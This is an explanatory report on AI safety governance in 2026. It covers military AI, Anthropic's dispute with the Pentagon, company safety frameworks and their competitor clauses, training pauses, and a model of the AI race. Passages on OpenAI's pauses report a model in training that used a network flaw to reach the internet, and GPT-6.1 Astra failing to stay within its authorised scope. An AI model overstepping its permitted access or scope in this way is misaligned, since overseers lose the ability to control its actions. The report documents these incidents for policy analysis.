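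South Korea's law is mild in practice. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law's compute threshold is also well above the largest Chinese training runs, so Korean developers are unlikely to reach it soon.

The government is paying for a "sovereign" model that is meant to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. It chose five teams in August 2025 and planned to eliminate the weaker ones in stages. In January 2026 it dropped Naver's cloud company and the AI business of the games company NC, and kept the teams led by LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. It rejected Naver's entry partly for using trained components from Alibaba's Qwen.

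Naver was the only one of the five with a full frontier safety framework. It had signed the Seoul commitments, and its framework provides for regular evaluations and for holding a model back until it has enough safeguards. The competition rewarded independence from foreign models, and Naver was eliminated despite its safety commitments. None of the three teams that went through came from a Seoul signatory.

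### What suppliers can and can't control

Western companies can influence safety in these countries in ways they can't in China. An American developer can attach conditions to access, such as account checks for an Indian bank or limits on how a Korean company uses a cyber model. A cloud provider can refuse to host a customer that breaks its terms, and the US government can go further by withholding chips.

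This influence weakens when a customer has an alternative. If an Indian company loses access to Claude, or finds the conditions too strict, it can rent a Chinese open-weight model from Sarvam. The June order, the most forceful use of American power so far, came from the US government, not from Anthropic's safety framework, and it gave allies and partners a reason to look for alternatives. A supplier that wants customers to accept safety conditions probably has to convince them that they will keep access as long as they meet those conditions.

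Hosting also creates a new risk of theft. When an American company runs a closed model in Abu Dhabi or Mumbai, it may have to keep a copy of the weights there. That data centre must then be as secure as the company's own at home, because thieves will look for the least secure copy.

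## Do company commitments reach military AI?

Company commitments have little effect on military AI. Frontier safety frameworks mainly cover misuse by criminals or hostile states, and models that escape control. Neither category includes an army using a model as its government intends. Western companies that limit military use mostly do so through usage policies and contracts, which a government can refuse to accept.

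AI laws leave a similar gap. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems that serve only military purposes.

### What armies use AI for

Many military AI systems are narrow. A drone that recognises tanks needs only a small vision model, trained on labelled pictures and run on board. The model can't write code or plan a campaign, and training it takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a frontier model. Frontier safety frameworks don't apply to such systems, however deadly they are.

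Armed forces use general-purpose models mostly for desk work, such as summarising intelligence, comparing plans, writing software or looking for flaws in an enemy's networks. A developer that sells access directly to a military can set conditions on use. It has less control when a contractor builds a product on its model, and almost none when an army downloads open weights.

### China buys from many companies

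In a 2025 study, CSET examined 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were among the main winners. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were suppliers with no declared state ownership, many of them founded after 2010. A safety commitment by DeepSeek or Alibaba would not bind these firms. The notices leave out classified contracts, so they may understate the role of state-owned groups in the most sensitive weapons.

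The PLA is also interested in open-weight models. Reuters reported in October 2025 finding a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek and could carry out support missions by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners.

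Tenders and papers are good evidence of what the PLA wants and what researchers say they can build, but weak evidence of what units use in the field. The speed of the Xi'an system doesn't show that its assessments were good.

Chinese military researchers have used American open-weight models too. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama. Meta's licence banned military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce the ban once people had downloaded the weights. Days after the report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

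### How autonomous are Russia's drones?

Russia's best-documented military AI is in its drones. Jamming often cuts the radio link between pilot and drone near the target, so both sides in Ukraine have added software that takes over for the last stretch. The pilot still chooses the target on the screen, but the software then locks on to it and keeps the drone following it if the signal drops. Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that such software raised the hit rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to 70–80%.

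In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for robots, on a Chinese-made circuit board inside the drone.

Wreckage can show that a drone has enough computing power to recognise targets, but not how often it attacks without a person's approval. Ukraine also has reasons to emphasise the threat. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread.

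None of the V2U's known parts required a frontier model. Nvidia signed the Seoul commitments, but these cover the AI models it develops, not what buyers do with its small computers. Export controls are more relevant, though a cheap part with many civilian uses is hard to track.

### India's defence bodies

India created a Defence AI Council, led by the defence minister, and a Defence AI Project Agency in 2019. The government planned to give the agency 100 crore rupees (about $12 million) a year for five years. The total is about a twentieth of the IndiaAI Mission's budget, though the armed services also spend their own money. In 2022, the defence ministry presented 75 AI products for tasks such as surveillance, logistics and speech analysis. Most appear to be narrow systems.

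India's armed forces launched an evaluation framework for military AI in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It works more like a purchasing standard than a frontier safety framework, because it helps the armed forces check whether a system does what they want. It has no known threshold above which they would reject a system as too dangerous.

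### How Western companies changed their limits

OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its services to harm people or develop weapons. By the end of the year it had agreed to work with Anduril, an arms company, on defences against drones.

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after its staff protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. It dropped the promise in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. That summer the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

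Anthropic also offered Claude to defence agencies, through the contractor Palantir, from late 2024. But it refused to let them use it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the technology for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person, though he didn't reject autonomous weapons in principle.

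On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours. The published terms allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's because Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban weapons that select their own targets. OpenAI also gives the Pentagon access to its models only through the cloud, which makes them harder to build into a weapon.

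### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, under two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California called it "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Her ruling still left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

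In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review.

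The appeals court's reasoning could affect other developers. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions, but held that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why". The judges relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block military tasks. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, often as part of their safety frameworks, so a government could cite these safeguards as a reason to exclude them as suppliers.

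Judge Lin, however, found that the Pentagon's assessment of the technical risk rested on a "core misunderstanding" of Anthropic's technology, which the company could easily have corrected. Anthropic had told her court that it can't alter or switch off a model already running on the military's classified systems. If so, the Pentagon has less reason to fear sabotage, but Anthropic has little ability to check whether the military keeps to its terms.

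### How the four countries voted

Governments could set limits that companies can't, but the main international texts so far are not legally binding. The three summits on responsible military AI took place in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the last summit endorsed its final text.

| Text | United States | China | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague summit, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No | No |
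| Seoul summit, 2024 | Endorsed | No | No | No |
| A Coruña summit, 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Not a party | Not a party |
| UN on autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee) | For | Abstained | Against | Against |
| UN on autonomous weapons, 2024 | For | Abstained | Against | Abstained |
| UN on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against | For* |
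| UN on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Against | Abstained | Against | Not reported |
| UN on military AI, 2025 | Against | For* | Against | For |
| UN on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against | Abstained |

\* Inferred from the lists in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), which name only the countries that voted against or abstained.

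The American position changed most. The United States supported the autonomous weapons resolution in 2023, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023), but opposed it in 2025 under President Trump. It objected to the separate resolution on military AI because it feared a global regime that would centralise control over a critical technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Yet in committee in 2025 it voted for at least six of the introductory paragraphs on autonomous weapons, a United Nations voting record shows, so it presumably objected more to where the process was heading than to the concerns in those paragraphs.

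Russia has been more consistent. According to TechInformed, its representative called the resolution unbalanced in 2023 and said such weapons could be more effective than a human operator and make fewer errors.

Between 2024 and 2025, India moved towards supporting the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. The 2024 resolution created new talks in New York, as Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* explains. The 2025 resolution left the work mainly to the existing Geneva talks, where any country can block a decision, and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticised it as too modest. India has long preferred the Geneva forum, which may explain its change. India also voted for a resolution on military AI more broadly, but abstained on two passages. It does not accept that human rights law creates obligations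 in armed conflict, according to *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025), from its Permanent Mission to the UN.

China has abstained from votes on autonomous weapons every year, though it says it favours a binding treaty once conditions are ripe. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, calls this deliberate ambiguity in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

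At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted rules for weapons with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding ones, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. In September, nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

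### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments agree more on human control of nuclear weapons than their UN votes suggest. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, a UN resolution demanded human control over nuclear command and communications systems. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, as RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes.

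These votes don't show that the governments want AI to launch nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France all opposed the resolution, but in 2022 they had promised to keep people in control of launch decisions. India, which abstained, also holds that human judgment must remain central, according to *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026). The resolution covers whole command systems, not only the decision to fire. Outsiders can't verify promises about either, because nuclear command systems are secret.

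### What a company can and can't control

A company can decide whether to work for a military, which uses to allow and whether to publish its model's weights. It has the most influence when its closed model is much better than the alternatives, because the military would have to use a worse one if the company refused. It has less influence when a rival will accept the work. The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours of breaking with Anthropic, though a new supplier can take months to replace tools a military already uses.

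Companies have no such influence over the vision models in Russian drones or the PLA's copies of DeepSeek, so supporters of the Pentagon's position can argue that Anthropic's limits restrain only the American side. This is a serious objection to refusing all military work, but a weaker one to Anthropic's two limits. An unreliable autonomous weapon also endangers the army that uses it, whatever China builds, and surveillance of Americans does little to offset Chinese or Russian weapons.

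If Congress wrote the companies' limits into law, they would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, but not the Chinese or Russian militaries. Binding those would take a treaty that Beijing and Moscow accepted and other countries could verify.

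## Have Western commitments held up under competition?

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its firmest safety promise because rivals might not match it. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor behaves recklessly. Despite these looser written promises, both companies have become more cautious in practice, at least for now. Later in 2026, they delayed training runs and held back models.

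### How the frameworks treat competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called the company's framework a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophes unless adequate safeguards were in place. The research centre GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready when a model reached the next danger level.

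Anthropic's promise already had exceptions. The first version, from 2023, allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. From October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. People still disagree about whether Anthropic ever promised to pause even if others did not. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant argued that a promise to delay "if needed" would be odd if it applied only when others delayed too.

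Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. In the July 2026 update, Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". But Anthropic also says this situation "has not yet arisen", so it loosened its commitment before any rival forced it to.

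An appendix lists what Anthropic still promises, depending on its competitors:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay a model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead".
- If all competitors at the same level have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

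These promises leave a large gap, because neither applies if several companies have similar models and one of them is careless or secretive. The first requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and the second requires strong evidence that every such competitor is careful. That company could be Chinese, since no major Chinese developer publishes full dangerous-capability tests, but it could also be American, since xAI scored an F in the Future of Life Institute's index.

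The first two promises also cover only "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic may be close to meeting the second condition. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of Anthropic's own use of AI. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

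Anthropic can still pause when no promise requires it. It added a sentence saying so in April, after readers found the first wording unclear.

OpenAI's provision, in its 2025 framework, is more limited. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" once it has rigorously confirmed the facts. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition alone would let OpenAI lower its safeguards to just above those of its most careless rival, so much depends on how OpenAI judges the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared.

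Under a less-discussed passage in the same framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This passage doesn't require a public announcement, so a rival's release could influence the decision without OpenAI formally invoking the competitor clause.

It is unclear whether the clause remained in the framework through 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still working on the update 11 days after it warned that Astra might be at that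 level.

Google DeepMind's framework is the vaguest of the three about competitors. The February 2025 version presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Google said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but didn't specify which developers, or how many, would have to do so.

None of these clauses names a country, so a careless release by xAI would count as much as one by DeepSeek. Anthropic comes closest to distinguishing between American and Chinese companies in its security recommendations, where it says developers should protect their weights against the strongest attackers outside any credible safety regime. Companies inside such a regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats. If American companies formed one without China, they would still need to protect their weights against Chinese state hackers.

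### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on the promise to secure model weights. The researchers scored only public evidence, so a company with good security measures that it hadn't disclosed could also have scored zero.

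Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, but took about three weeks to publish even a short account of its safety tests. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which it denied. In February 2026, the watchdog The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI had left out required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

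Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that it finished one round of tests under its first framework three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. The lapses are small, but the missing techniques matter more than the missed deadline because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic now promises that a third party will review about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but the review won't assess whether those procedures made its models safe.

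California's Senate Bill 53, which holds large developers to their published frameworks, may add less than it appears to. Anthropic addresses the legal requirements in a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has also published a separate document for regulators. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that a company will write one set of rules for the law and another "for real". A promise that appears only in the voluntary document may therefore be easier to drop.

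Embedded evaluators could provide a better check. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside experts access similar to an employee's. METR spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to the technology blog Tech Trenches. Mowshowitz supports embedded evaluators but thinks the access has fallen short of the promise because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets.

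### What the companies held back in 2026

Anthropic had already restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April. From August, both companies also began to interrupt their own research and training.

| Made public | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules | Until it met them |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
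| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended |
| 26 October | Anthropic | Pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
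| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to develop more capable ones | 14 days after training |

Most of OpenAI's steps followed an incident or a worrying test result. The restrictions on Astra are the most clearly tied to a published threshold. They included isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios reported that OpenAI presented the August measures as more than a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said staff couldn't continue the affected work until it met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked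 startup*).

The 11-day pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also says that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

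Anthropic's delay was different because, by its own account, no incident caused it. Amodei said the company wanted better security for the new model's weights and better alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the delay will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied by January.

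The 14-day rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that makes future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a small first step (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

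Some competitors kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's call for pacing in September, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The same month, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

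Google's releases show that a company that slows down can't count on its main competitors to wait. They don't prove that Google was less careful, since it may have met its own safety standards without a public pause. In June, Anthropic had pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Its delay of pretraining had no such condition, so Anthropic went further than its written promises required.

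### Was the restraint real?

The critics' strongest point is that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay. Anthropic never published a schedule showing the original November date, and outsiders won't see when pretraining begins in January. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models. If so, it might have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, and the "delay" would be part of its normal cycle.

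Anthropic also kept selling new products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. On 19 November it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings this year have repeatedly come at around the same time as a product launch or a financing event.

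The share price is weak evidence because a major index added the stock that same day and index funds had to buy it. The timing of the essay also counts partly against the idea that Anthropic used the delay to sell its shares. The essay came out after the offering, too late to raise the price at which Anthropic sold those shares, though it could still benefit existing shareholders. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its prospectus on 26 October, warning that safety measures could slow its progress compared with its competitors and reduce its revenue.

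The prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in it could expose Anthropic to legal action. Even Tech Trenches believes that the company moved something, and another commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought an employee would probably expose a fake pause. But Anthropic might have spent part of that time on other work anyway.

Another reply is that the delay involved other sacrifices. According to a commenter who had read the essay closely, Anthropic moved a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. Amodei wrote in October that, by holding back Mythos, Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead over its competitors.

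The continued product launches are a weaker objection than they seem, because a delay in pretraining mainly affects models that would come out months later and wouldn't reduce this quarter's sales. The commitment will be harder to keep in January if Google or OpenAI is ahead by then and Anthropic's security work isn't finished. Anthropic would then have to either extend the delay or lower its standard.

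The 14-day rule is harder to defend as a promise. Anthropic decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research, and no outsider is known to check which jobs use the new model. The two can overlap, because a tool that helps researchers find dangerous behaviour may also help them make the next model more capable. Amodei writes that self-regulation by big technology companies can't be relied on alone.

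He presents this as an argument for legislation, but critics also doubt the legislation Anthropic has proposed. A draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress became public in October. It would have allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a judge to halt a model, and the department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic policy lead said soon afterwards that the company would change that part. Amodei writes in his November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

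OpenAI's restraint is somewhat easier to see from outside, because customers can tell that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't arrive in October, although they can't check why. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so it still had a leading model to sell. Neither company has yet shown that it would accept being clearly behind for long.

### Is the pressure Chinese or American?

In the same essay, Amodei says that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, but only 12–23% of a lead of six to 12 months. On these figures, the delay could let American rivals overtake Anthropic long before it let a Chinese company do so.

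Anthropic's clause works the same way. Anthropic promises to delay only while it has a significant lead, and OpenAI or Google would normally end that lead before DeepSeek could. Anthropic also withdrew its unconditional promise without Chinese companies having caught up. It cited the general risk that rivals would carry on without safeguards, and admitted that they had not yet done so.

China matters more in the argument against stopping AI development altogether. Amodei says a pause is undesirable partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In September he called for pacing development, but also supported tighter chip controls and action against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Concern about China therefore limits how much restraint he will support, even when China isn't the nearest competitor.

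A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic felt able to slow down because distillation had become harder and Chinese companies were falling behind. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain OpenAI's pauses, which began in August 2026, before the new American rule on rented chips, and were mostly a response to what its own models had done.

If American companies agreed on a common pace, Chinese competition could become the more pressing reason to weaken safety commitments. Each company would have less to fear from its American rivals, and the nearest competitors outside the agreement would probably be Chinese. Anthropic's clauses mention competitors but no country, so competition from a Chinese developer could then weaken a promise that for now depends mainly on companies in California.

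## If American companies slowed down, would Chinese companies overtake them?

Chinese companies would probably not overtake American ones during a slowdown of a few months, because much of their progress depends on American models and chips. A slowdown lasting years would be riskier, especially if American companies stopped using AI to speed up their research while Chinese companies started doing so.

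The argument against slowing down holds only if three claims are all true: Chinese companies would carry on at full speed, they would overtake American companies before the slowdown ended, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers a slowdown avoids.

### Who opposes a slowdown

According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, President Trump doesn't want to risk the American lead and has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks he is right. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports similar views from Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on AI development. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on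 AI, said the country was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

Johnson was rejecting a moratorium, which Amodei has not proposed, and many safety rules would hardly slow anyone down. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, supporters of regulation usually want the biggest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models can help with mass-casualty attacks, and tell the government if they can. The blog calls these requests relatively cheap. The fear of being overtaken is a more serious objection to measures that would delay progress by months, such as a cap on computing power.

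### Amodei's middle position

Amodei wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping training, so that safety work can keep up. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Until they reach one, he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead.

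Suppose American companies are seven months ahead and cut their rate of progress by half, while Chinese companies continue as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so it lasts 14 months. During that time the American companies make only seven months' progress, which gives safety researchers seven extra months, the same length as the original lead.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By that standard, a seven-month lead is too short, which helps explain why Anthropic wants the American government to lengthen it.

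In May 2026, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In the better one, tighter chip controls and less distillation have given the United States the 12-to-24-month lead mentioned earlier, so China can't match a breakthrough made in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the worse one, the US government has left loopholes in its controls or loosened them. Chinese models are close behind American ones, and the Chinese government has pushed businesses and the army to adopt them quickly. Huawei and Alibaba data centres offer cheap, slightly weaker AI around the world.

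Anthropic warns in the introduction that Chinese companies could overtake America, but in its detailed version of the worse scenario they are still a few months behind. Its main worry there is a close race, which it argues puts more pressure on companies to release models without proper testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

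A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

If two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader, with an advantage of Δ, chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Doing so gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It therefore gains nothing by cutting safety as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the other team a reason to undercut it.

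The numbers below illustrate the rule and are not estimates of the real race:

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (Δ/*e*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the first row, the second team would have to cut its safety level to just below 0.2 to win, for an expected payoff of about 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by cutting safety. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a level just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of about 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 it could expect from losing.

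Halving the enmity has the same effect on safety as doubling the lead. If American chip controls doubled both the lead and the enmity, as in the last row, the leader would have no more room for safety than before.

In the model, the relevant lead is the one over the nearest rival, which for Anthropic is usually OpenAI or Google rather than a Chinese company. Adding teams also increases the danger in the model when all teams know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams merge or form joint projects. An agreement between American companies on a common pace could have a similar effect.

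Several of the model's assumptions don't fit the present race. The model's race ends when one team wins, but several companies can reach the same capability one after another, and Anthropic says there is no finish line. Only the winner's safety matters in the model, but a follower's open-weight AI model can also help someone carry out an attack. The model also treats the teams' capabilities as independent. This is its most misleading assumption when applied to a slowdown, because Chinese companies learn from American AI models, so the leader's pace affects the follower's.

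Precautions may also slow companies less than the model assumes. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier pace that avoided such setbacks might not slow a company down at all. This argument is plausible for accidents that more testing would have caught, but it can't justify a large cut in computing power by itself.

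Other papers disagree about whether the danger would restrain competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which competitors deploy AI as if there were no risk, however large the possible catastrophe. If a disaster would hurt everyone no matter who caused it, a developer that expects its rivals to keep going can't protect itself by holding back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country shouldn't treat its rival's behaviour as fixed. If that is right, racing may not serve a country's own interests.

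### Would Chinese companies carry on at full speed?

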